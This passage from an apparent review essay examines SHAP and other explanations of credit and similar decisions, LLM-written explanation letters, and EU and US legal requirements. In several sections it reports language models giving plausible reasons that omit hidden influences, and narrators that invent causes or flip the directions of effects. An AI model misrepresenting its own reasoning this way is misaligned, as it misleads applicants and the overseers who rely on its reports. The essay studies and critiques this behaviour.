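Feature attributions produced a small but statistically significant gain of 0.11 over predictions alone. Counterfactual explanations and explanations by example did no better. These gains may be overstated, because across all types of explanation, the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk.

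Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, so trials of that kind with professional fraud analysts provide separate evidence. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three analysts review real transactions in three stages, first with only the transaction data, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter as well. The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster and much less accurate, and the explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy.

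This supports using attributions when analysts have to work with a score anyway. But analysts saw the explanations only in the last stage, so practice may account for some of the recovery. A follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), added a makeshift explanation as a control. If analysts did equally well with it, the content of the real explanations would be unlikely to be what helped them. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that explanations did not help with fraud detection or with matching papers to peer reviewers.

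### More confidence without more accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent trial of SHAP. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky. They worked with one of eight versions of Shapley values or with no explanation. The table gives odds ratios for five of the versions, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

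| How the software filled in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, values drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Interventional, values drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Observational | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. Three substantially raised participants' confidence: the observational version, the one that used average values, and one that used counterfactual cases. The increases for the two interventional versions were small enough to be due to chance, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues overstate the result when they write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence.

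The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the interventional version with separate draws, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If participants were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to being right about 71% to 84% of the time with one, so the trial can't rule out a useful gain.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because analysts can also become more confident about overruling the score. The results show more clearly that an organisation can't use its reviewers' confidence as evidence that explanations are working.

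People's feelings about the system as a whole are also a poor guide to whether explanations help. Reinhard and colleagues found that explanations consistently made systems seem more transparent and often increased trust, but some studies found no effect on trust or a negative one. Explanations were especially likely to leave trust unchanged or reduce it when the model's accuracy was low or moderate. That may be good, since people should trust an inaccurate model less.

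### Common misreadings

People can mistake an attribution for a cause in the world, as many of the business researchers in the review by Ragodos and colleagues did. A loan officer who repeatedly sees large negative attributions for low incomes could come to believe that low income makes people default, and might then apply that belief to cases the model never scored. In an investment experiment that Haag describes, explanations changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

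Applicants are more likely to read attributions as advice on what to change. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) gives the example of past delinquency, which can be crucial to a credit decision although no future effort can undo it. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined explanations that name up to four features for each person denied credit, and found that SHAP and LIME can pick features that are uninformative or misleading. The paper proposes scoring features by whether changing them could get the person approved. For a logistic regression on home-equity credit data, this method could provide an explanation for only 56.1% of the people refused. The others had no such feature to change, and a list of attributions would not show them this. These are calculations about credit models, so they show how harmful the misreading could be but not how often applicants make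 it.

People can also mistake large attributions for a sign that a prediction is certain. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 97% chance of repaying. One applicant also gets 97%, with attributions close to zero. Another gets 60%, with attributions that add up to −37 percentage points. The second applicant's chart has much longer bars, although the prediction is far less certain. The attributions also don't show how many similar people were in the training data. A separate confidence score can help people decide how far to trust a prediction, but, as Reinhard and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how the model reached that prediction.

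### Experts and the people they decide about

Most of this evidence concerns people who use a model to make decisions about others. Attributions have not been clearly more useful to the experts among them. In the trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, professional analysts were generally faster than other participants but no more accurate. Reinhard and colleagues cite a study of clinicians in which explanations usefully complemented an AI's treatment recommendations, but the study measured whether clinicians accepted the advice, not how patients fared. They also cite an experiment in which counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance among both experts and laypeople.

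Evidence on working loan officers is harder to find. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants take the lender's role and decide on loan applications. In the first study, they practise on eight applications and then judge eight more, which is very different from doing the job for years.

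There is much less evidence about the people affected by automated decisions, and it mostly concerns how fair a decision seems. Among the experiments that Reinhard and colleagues review, one found that the style of explanation affected how just a decision seemed, and another found that explanations made people feel more fairly informed. A third found that explanations alone didn't significantly change whom people blamed. Many experiments in the review used invented scenarios or mock-ups, so participants often had little at stake.

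An applicant can feel fairly treated and still have no idea that the refusal was based on a false record. A better test would be to give people a refusal letter, ask them what would have changed the decision, and check their answers against the model. They also have to be asked how much the score would change. In the lender's example, someone who misreads −27.5 as the gain from a high income would predict a score of 57.5 and still correctly predict approval.

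### Are presentation and training to blame?

Defenders of attribution can reply that these experiments tested bad charts on untrained readers, which is partly true. In a preliminary study, *ContextualSHAP* (2025) added written explanations to SHAP charts. One group's average clarity rating rose from 1.55 with the chart alone to 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with text tailored to the context. Participants with domain expertise could already interpret the charts and preferred something concise. Reinhard and colleagues also cite work that found written summaries more effective than graphs.

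Clarity ratings don't measure understanding, and Hase and Bansal found that ratings poorly predicted which explanations helped. Better wording may not improve decisions either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations left accuracy unchanged, while neutral ones made people follow the AI more often.

The trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is the best test of the reply because it used the same layout for every version of SHAP, with a bar chart and reasons in plain language. Clarity still varied greatly between versions, so the numbers themselves mattered. Participants found the version with separately drawn values clearest and the one that used zeros most confusing. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers might expect the opposite.

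Lack of training is also only a partial explanation. Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists, the participants in the alert experiments had basic knowledge of explainable machine learning, and the fraud analysts knew their field. Such background is not the same as being taught what a SHAP value is, so better teaching could still prevent some misreadings. But training can't give readers information that the attributions don't contain, such as how much a higher income would raise the score.

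## From scores to a coherent account of reasons

An applicant who asks why they were refused usually expects an answer in sentences, and a list of attributions leaves out much of what that answer would contain. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. According to this research, people ask why one thing happened instead of another (Miller calls the thing that didn't happen the "foil"). They expect to hear one or two causes out of many, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

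A coherent account of a refusal needs a contrast, the factors that matter to that contrast, and the links between those factors. Because the lender applied a cut-off, the account must also state the cut-off and why each factor is relevant.

### Checking the loan explanation

SHAP values do contain a contrast, between the applicant's score of 30 and the average of 45. But the applicant's foil is approval. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that when there are only two outcomes, explaining the contrast is nearly the same as giving a counterfactual. Here the counterfactual is that a high income would have led to approval.

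Applicants may have other contrasts in mind. One might ask why a colleague got the loan and they didn't, and the lender can come closer to answering by using the colleague as the comparison case. Another might ask why the lender said yes last year and no this year. Suppose the applicant's file hasn't changed but the lender has raised its threshold from 25 to 50. If SHAP compares this year's file with last year's, every attribution is zero, because only the threshold changed.

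Attribution scores also partly provide the second element, selection. Ranking them by size is one way to select, and in the FinRegLab tests it worked fairly well for picking four features out of hundreds. People, however, select with the contrast in mind. Miller gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a beetle instead of a spider. Saying that the animal has six legs is enough, although a full account would also cover its eyes and wings. For the refused applicant, income alone separates refusal from approval, so the clean record's +12.5 doesn't belong among the reasons.

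SHAP values don't show how factors are related. In the lender's formula, a clean record is worth 20 points to someone with a low income and 40 to someone with a high one. SHAP splits this joint effect between the two features. The lender could report it separately, which would give −25 for income, +15 for the record and −5 for the combination, but an applicant would still need someone to explain what the −5 means. Analyzing the formula also can't reveal relationships outside the model, such as a recent illness that caused the applicant's low income.

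The lender can state the threshold in one sentence, but showing that income is relevant is harder. Attributions don't show how well income predicts repayment, so the lender has to check its loan records. Miller also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification gives reasons to think the decision is good and may leave out how anyone reached it.

A letter with all five elements might read:

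> We refused your application because your income is below $35,000. Your score was 30, and we approve applications that score 50 or more. Your clean repayment record added 20 points, but no repayment record can bring a low-income application up to 50. With a higher income, you would have scored 90. We count income because borrowers below this line have missed payments more often.

Neither −27.5 nor +12.5 appears in this letter. The lender took the points from its formula, the threshold from its policy and the last sentence from its records. That sentence describes only a statistical association, which applicants may find unsatisfying, but the lender can't honestly claim more without causal evidence. If the model had hundreds of features and no readable formula, the lender would need attributions or something similar to decide which facts to test and mention.

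### Turning attributions into prose

A common remedy now is to have a language model, the narrator, write the explanation. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP, the model's prediction, and a table of feature values and attributions. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of up to eight sentences that covered the features with the largest attributions and ended with a summary. The prompt also stated whether the prediction had turned out to be correct, which a lender can't know when it refuses a loan.

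The simplest narrators only restate the numbers. In an example from *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), the input is a house's living area of 2,090 square feet with an attribution of 16,382.07, and the output is a sentence saying that the living area raises the predicted price by about $16,400.

Newer pipelines supply some of what SHAP lacks. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave the narrator the predicted probability, the threshold and the average feature values of approved applicants. One resulting narrative compared the 48 months a refused applicant had requested for repayment with the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. This provides a better contrast than an attribution alone, but it still doesn't show that asking for 18 months would have led to approval.

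To grade the narratives, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had a second language model extract each feature's value, rank and direction of effect from the text. A program then compared these with the original table. Over four runs, the four models tested as narrators got at least 96% of the directions and 82–98% of the ranks right. Members of the research team who wrote explanations from the same tables got about 97% of the directions and 94–97% of the ranks right, so the best model, GPT-4o, did about as well as they did.

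Zytek and colleagues had GPT-4o grade accuracy, completeness and fluency, and they calculated conciseness from the word count. They found a trade-off between style and accuracy. Without examples, the narrator scored a perfect 4 for accuracy but only 2.5 for fluency. Five handwritten examples raised fluency to 3.6 and lowered accuracy to 3.1. The best overall mix, one handwritten example and three that the software had generated and checked, scored 3.8 for accuracy and 3.7 for fluency.

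Faulty grading may explain some of the lost accuracy. On one data set about malicious PDF files, every narrative scored zero for accuracy, and Zytek and colleagues suspect that the grader marked down phrases such as "the larger file size" because it had no information about typical sizes. But the narrator lacked that information too, so "larger" was a guess and marking it down was reasonable. One of the handwritten examples is also questionable. In explaining the prediction for one student, it adds that "male students tend to be more likely to fail", which an attribution for a single student can't show.

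### What the narrator adds

Suppose a narrator receives only the loan applicant's two feature values and the attributions of −27.5 and +12.5, and writes:

> Because your income is low, you would have little money left for repayments in an emergency. Your clean record shows that you are responsible, but it did not outweigh this risk.

Both values, both directions and the ranking are correct, so this text would pass all three checks by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues. But the numbers don't measure emergencies or money left over, and the applicant may have large savings. The second sentence suggests that a better record might have been enough, but no record would have been enough at a threshold of 50.

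Published narratives contain similar additions. In the study by Martens and colleagues, a story about one student says that poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". Its input table contained a health rating and the rating's attribution, but nothing about focus. Another story in the paper describes a refused loan applicant as living "in their own house", although the input table lists the applicant as renting.

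Narrators often add causes because developers ask for them. The prompt that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used tells the narrator to suggest why each feature could have had its effect. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that good explanations need cause and effect and a continuous structure, because people understand events through stories. They propose seven measures of these qualities. One of them shuffles the sentences and calculates how much the text's perplexity rises, meaning how much less predictable it becomes to a language model:

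$$\text{continuity} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

Shuffling should disrupt a story but change little in a plain list of attributions, because attributions form a sum, and a sum is the same in any order. A narrator that scores well on this measure has therefore probably added a sequence of its own. Cedro and Martens give a credit example whose narrative describes a model that "starts by looking at" the amount requested and then moves on to the applicant's age. SHAP averages over every possible order of the features, so its scores contain no such sequence.

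An experiment by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggests that narrators also rely on their own expectations about the directions. The team reversed the sign of every attribution, and the order of importance, before passing the table to the narrator. The narrators often replaced a strange claim with a plausible one. Between 15% and 31% of the directions in the text matched the original signs, depending on the narrator, and on credit data 21% to 40% did. Almost none would have matched if the narrators had simply reported what they received.

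The high accuracy on ordinary tables is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a language model would have guessed many of the correct directions anyway. If a lender's model penalises people for something harmless, an applicant or auditor needs to know, but a narrator may obscure it.

The added causes are also hard to check automatically. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried using perplexity to find unreasonable ones. It worked for 42 of 47 statements that they had deliberately made less sensible, but it gave no consistent signal on the narratives with reversed signs.

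### Error rates in recent tests

Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain the same 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each narrative covered the three features with the largest attributions. The table gives the percentage of correct statements:

| Narrator | Values | Directions | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
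| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

Even the best result for directions was an error rate of 1.4% per feature. With three features per letter, between 1.4% and 4.2% of letters would contain at least one wrong direction, so a lender that sent 100,000 refusals would mislead between 1,400 and 4,200 people. More expensive models were more faithful, so the newest ones may well do better than any in the table.

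In 86% of the direction errors, the narrator presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More of the women had experience in that range, so the narrator described the most important feature correctly for 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

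For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three of the top features pointed towards passing. The two Mistral models then described some of these favourable features as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". This happened partly because the features were chosen by absolute size, which left the models with no reason to give for the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues had set the threshold at a 10% predicted risk of failing, so a student could be very likely to pass and still have to take the classes. The prompt included this threshold, so the models could have explained the decision honestly.

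Narrators also gave reasons that the model couldn't have used. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 27.9% of the narratives for students in poor health. Nearly half of these mentions were claims that health affected the outcome, even though the prompt stated that the model didn't use health. Leaving health out of the prompt removed nearly all such mentions.

Developers can reduce errors that they can check against the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses one language model to extract the values, ranks and directions from a draft. A simple program then lists the mismatches and sends them back to the narrator. After three rounds, the best setup had reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. A rule-based check found no wrong directions in 500 explanations of SHAP values produced by *NotAI.AI* (2026), a system that detects AI-written text.

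Language models are less dependable as judges. In the NotAI.AI test, two of them accepted the directions in 98.8% and 95.4% of the explanations, but their agreement on which ones to reject was only slightly better than chance. A lender would do better to check directions with a program, but it can't check a claim about emergencies that way, because the table contains nothing to compare the claim with. The safest rule may be to forbid the narrator to add any causes, though that would make the story somewhat worse.

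### Do readers prefer prose, and does it help them?

Readers like these narratives. In the study by Martens and colleagues, members of the public judged them convincing 93.2% of the time, and data scientists 77.8%. Five of the data scientists objected that the narratives made assumptions that might not be correct. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding generated text to explanation charts raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26.

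There is some evidence of real understanding as well. Martens and colleagues asked 68 people questions about credit decisions, using a story for one version of each question and a SHAP chart for the other:

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
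| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The first is very large, but the narrator was instructed to end every story with a summary, which nearly gave readers the answer. The gain on the second task is more impressive because that task concerns what the model would do.

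It is unclear whether the story form itself helps. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people either a story or a direct description of the same causal facts. The story readers had 1.55 times the odds of answering correctly, but the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10. In a second analysis, the ratio was 1.89 and just statistically significant. These stories also had an advantage over SHAP narratives, because the software generated them from a causal diagram, which gave it causal links to narrate.

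Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested highly rated narratives about energy forecasts on five tasks and found no gain in accuracy on any. On the first task, accuracy was 41.7% with the SHAP values and performance figures alone, and 39.2% with a narrative added. Narratives made unreliable predictions harder to notice. They also raised confidence, but so did placebo text with no useful content. The judges in these experiments were language models standing in for people, so the results are only weak evidence about human readers. They fit the trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, in which some SHAP explanations made people more confident but none made them reliably more accurate.

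### When a language model decides and gives its own reasons

An organisation could skip attributions and ask a language model to decide on an application and explain the decision. The explanation may contain every element of a coherent account, including a contrast, a rule and a reason why each factor matters. But the model can write a convincing reason whether or not that reason affected the decision. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) treats it as established that language models produce plausible explanations that misrepresent what influenced a decision.

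The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that justified the choice but hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to the questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

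Both studies used multiple-choice questions and older models, so the percentages may not apply to a current model that assesses loans. The studies do show that a model's reasoning can be incomplete even when the model writes it before its answer. For example, a model influenced by an applicant's postcode could give a sensible explanation based on income and never mention the postcode.

The organisation can test a stated reason by changing the relevant fact and running the model again. If the stated reason is low income but the model still refuses the same applicant with a high income, the reason is at best incomplete. The organisation should also change facts that the reason leaves out, such as the postcode, since a hidden influence won't appear in the text.

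Another approach is to compare a model's own description of its features with its attributions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* prompts language models to state whether each feature has a positive, neutral or negative impact on a financial classification. A mismatch with SHAP wouldn't necessarily mean that the description was wrong, because the prompt is about the feature in general, while attributions can vary between cases. In the lender's example, income has a negative attribution for some applicants and a positive one for others.

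Fluent reasons can be false even in a court judgment. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) gives an example of the fabrications that generative AI brings into legal work: a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained made-up quotations and cited a case that apparently never existed. Readers could look up the opinion's citations, but an applicant whose letter says that their finances "suggest instability" has nothing to look up.

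### Human officials also construct reasons afterwards

A defender of generated reasons can reply that people are no better at explaining their own decisions. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, none of them mentioned its position. A loan officer who rejected an applicant out of dislike could just as sincerely write a letter citing income. Miller also notes that people explain things to persuade or to assign blame, and that the explainer's aims may differ from the listener's.

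This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a reason reproduce the whole process behind a decision, since no official could do that. It is a weaker excuse for a false statement about the decision. If an officer writes that a clean record counted against someone when it counted in their favour, the letter is wrong regardless of how the officer's mind works.

The comparison with a human officer also makes the narrator look better than it is. An officer explaining their own decision has at least some access to what they were thinking, and the applicant can ask a follow-up question. A narrator working from SHAP values took no part in the decision and has only a few numbers and a request for a convincing letter. One biased officer affects the applicants they see, but a narrator can repeat the same mistake in nearly every letter where a certain feature appears, as GPT-4o mini did with work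 experience.

People tolerate some uncertainty about an official's real reasons partly because nobody can put the same official back in the same position with one fact changed. A lender can rerun its model with one fact changed in seconds, so it has much less excuse for giving a reason it hasn't tested.

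## What the law requires and what a person can contest

An applicant refused credit in the European Union or the United States has a legal right to some explanation. European law ties that right to contesting the decision, while American law mainly requires the lender to name the factors that counted most. Neither requires SHAP or any other specific method, so lenders have to judge whether a list of attributions is enough.

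### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated process alone makes a significant decision about them. Article 22(3) gives most of them the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing. The court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles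 actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough.

The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, read the judgment as pointing towards counterfactual explanations of the individual case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person gets to see.

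A bare list of SHAP values probably falls short of this standard. The figure of −27.5 is concise, but it comes from a separate calculation that the lender didn't use in its decision. The lender did apply the principle that no applicant with a low income can reach 50 points.

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive has covered any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The consumer has a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also request a review without first proving an error.

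Article 86 of the AI Act covers a wider range of decisions, including many in hiring, education and public benefits. It entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Górski (2026) therefore concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that it doesn't apply to credit scoring. Article 86 could matter more to a rejected job candidate if a manager made the final decision and the GDPR right didn't apply.

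The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the obligations for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It left the wording of Article 86 unchanged, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It is debatable whether the delay also applies to that article. Article 86 is in a separate section on remedies, which suggests that it doesn't, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so an employer could argue that candidates can't rely on it until December 2027.

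### Stated reasons for credit denial in the US

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons for a denial. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and a list of more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

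The commentary doesn't require much beyond that. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant's residence was too short. The lender must also disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if that isn't the actual reason. A circular is only the agency's reading of the law, and the agency can withdraw it. The duty to give accurate reasons would remain, because it comes from the act and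 Regulation B.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons in a credit scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those whose total score was at or just above the cut-off. For a points table, the first method gives the same numbers as interventional SHAP with all applicants as the comparison group. SHAP extends the idea to models in which a factor has no fixed number of points.

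The choice between the two can change the letter. Take the applicant with a low income and a blemished record, who scores 10 under the lender's original formula:

| Comparison group | Income attribution | Record attribution | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −22.5 | −12.5 | Income and repayment record |
| Applicants at the cut-off of 50 | −40 | 0 | Income |

A clean record alone would have raised this applicant's score to 30, which is still too low for approval, while a high income alone would have raised it to 50, which is enough. The second letter is therefore more useful to the applicant, but the commentary allows either comparison.

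### From ranked attributions to a letter

Suppose a larger lender calculates these attributions for a refused applicant:

| Feature | Attribution in points |
|---|---|
| Monthly income | −12 |
| Total card balances | −9 |
| Share of card limits used | −8 |
| Number of cards at their limit | −7 |
| Recent credit applications | −6 |
| Time in current job | −5 |
| Age of oldest account | +10 |

The lender could turn them into stated reasons as follows:

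1. It removes features that helped the applicant, so the long credit history disappears.
2. It combines features that describe the same thing. The three card features become "card debt", with a total of −24.
3. It ranks the groups and keeps the four most negative: card debt, income, recent applications and time in current job.
4. It replaces each with a standard phrase, such as "too many recent applications for credit".

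The second step matters a great deal. Without it, income would come first and the other three reasons would all be about card debt.

The finished letter doesn't show that card debt counted twice as much as income and nearly five times as much as time in the job. It also leaves out the score, the cut-off and any interaction between features. The applicant could spend two years paying off the cards without knowing whether that would be enough. In the FinRegLab tests, changing the four named features usually wasn't enough.

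Most of this loss would occur even if the attributions were perfect, because a lender can comply with Regulation B by sending a short list of factors. But the regulation does not prohibit the lender from adding the score, the cut-off or the result of rerunning the model with less card debt.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which explanation methods best fit the AI Act. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then weighted each property by how strongly they thought each article of the Act required it.

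For Article 86, they require an explanation to name only features that influenced the output, to miss none that did, to be stable, and to be short. Resistance to manipulation counts half. A method also has to be able to explain a single decision after the fact. Their formula gives these results for five of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
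| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules chosen with SHAP's help) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP leads because of its perfect marks for faithfulness, which are hard to defend. Observational SHAP can assign importance to features that a model never uses, and any version can give zero to a feature that determines the output. If both marks fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's overall score would be 0.67, just below Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking holds when the legal weights change, but they didn't vary the marks in the same way. ChatGPT drafted the marks, although the three researchers revised every one.

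None of the criteria measures whether a person could use the explanation to contest a decision, although Sovrano and colleagues describe this as a purpose of Article 86. They caution that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. A developer choosing between tools can reasonably start with the ranking, but a lender shouldn't cite it as evidence that SHAP values satisfy the law.

### What explanations can prove about a decision

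Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards. They distinguish two ways in which a refusal can be wrong. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the features x, is above the lender's threshold τ. The epistemically correct decision is

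$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (approve)} & \text{if } P(\text{repays} \mid x) > \tau \\ 0 \text{ (refuse)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A lender knows neither the future nor the true probability, so it relies on a model's estimate.

The usual argument for explanations is that people can check them against common sense. For example, if an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, something seems wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such comparisons and assume in each that the common-sense rule is correct.

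One way to contest a decision is to combine a counterfactual with the rule that very similar people should get the same decision. Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns $34,900 but would approve the same person at $35,000. If both cases deserve the same decision, one of them was decided wrongly, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal.

The second combines LIME with the rule that an increase in some feature should never hurt the applicant. If LIME gives income a negative coefficient, and the surrogate's average squared error is smaller than the variance of its income term, the model's estimated probability must be wrong somewhere nearby. This conclusion is weaker than the first, because every decision may still be right. An estimate that falls from 40% to 38% as income rises is suspicious, but both figures mean refusal at a threshold of 80%.

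The third uses Anchors, a method that searches for a short rule that nearly always keeps the decision the same among similar cases. Suppose an anchor shows that the model refuses 95% of nearby cases with low incomes, while an applicant believes that ten years of clean repayments should be enough for approval. If more than 5% of the nearby cases have both a low income and ten clean years, the model must refuse at least one of them, which is an error if the applicant's rule is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude only that the model makes an error somewhere nearby. But if ten clean years are enough and the applicant has them, the refusal is wrong, and the applicant doesn't need an anchor to show it.

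Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Shapley values only in a footnote, and judge them even less favourably. Because Shapley values depend heavily on the model's outputs for cases far from the applicant's, they can't reliably show even that the model is inaccurate near the applicant's case. The paper gives no separate theorem for this, but it fits Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that an attribution can be the same whether the model's output rises or falls near the case.

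These results concern what would justify reversing a decision. It should take less evidence to get the decision reviewed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. A suspicious LIME coefficient could reasonably be enough to trigger a review.

### Three better grounds for contesting

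Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that do bear on the applicant's own case.

**Conflicting predictions.** When equally accurate models disagree about the same person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Suppose 100 such models, all produced by the same selection process, split 60 to 40 in favour of refusing an applicant. If refusal is correct, 40% of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 60% are. So a model drawn at random from this process has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the chance is at least

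$$\theta = \min\{P(\text{approve}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}$$

where both probabilities refer to the random choice of model.

The 40% figure shows how much the outcome depended on the choice of model, which is a strong argument for human review but a weaker one for automatic approval. It isn't the probability that the refusal is wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the lender's model got it right, however many others disagreed. Even if all 100 models agreed, they could all be wrong, because they may have learned the same error from the same data.

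If the lender's file wrongly lists a low income for someone with a high income and a clean record, correcting it raises the score from 30 to 90. The lender could then defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To find such errors, people need to see the data the lender used and test corrected values. American law helps with the first need by letting applicants who were denied based on a credit report get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

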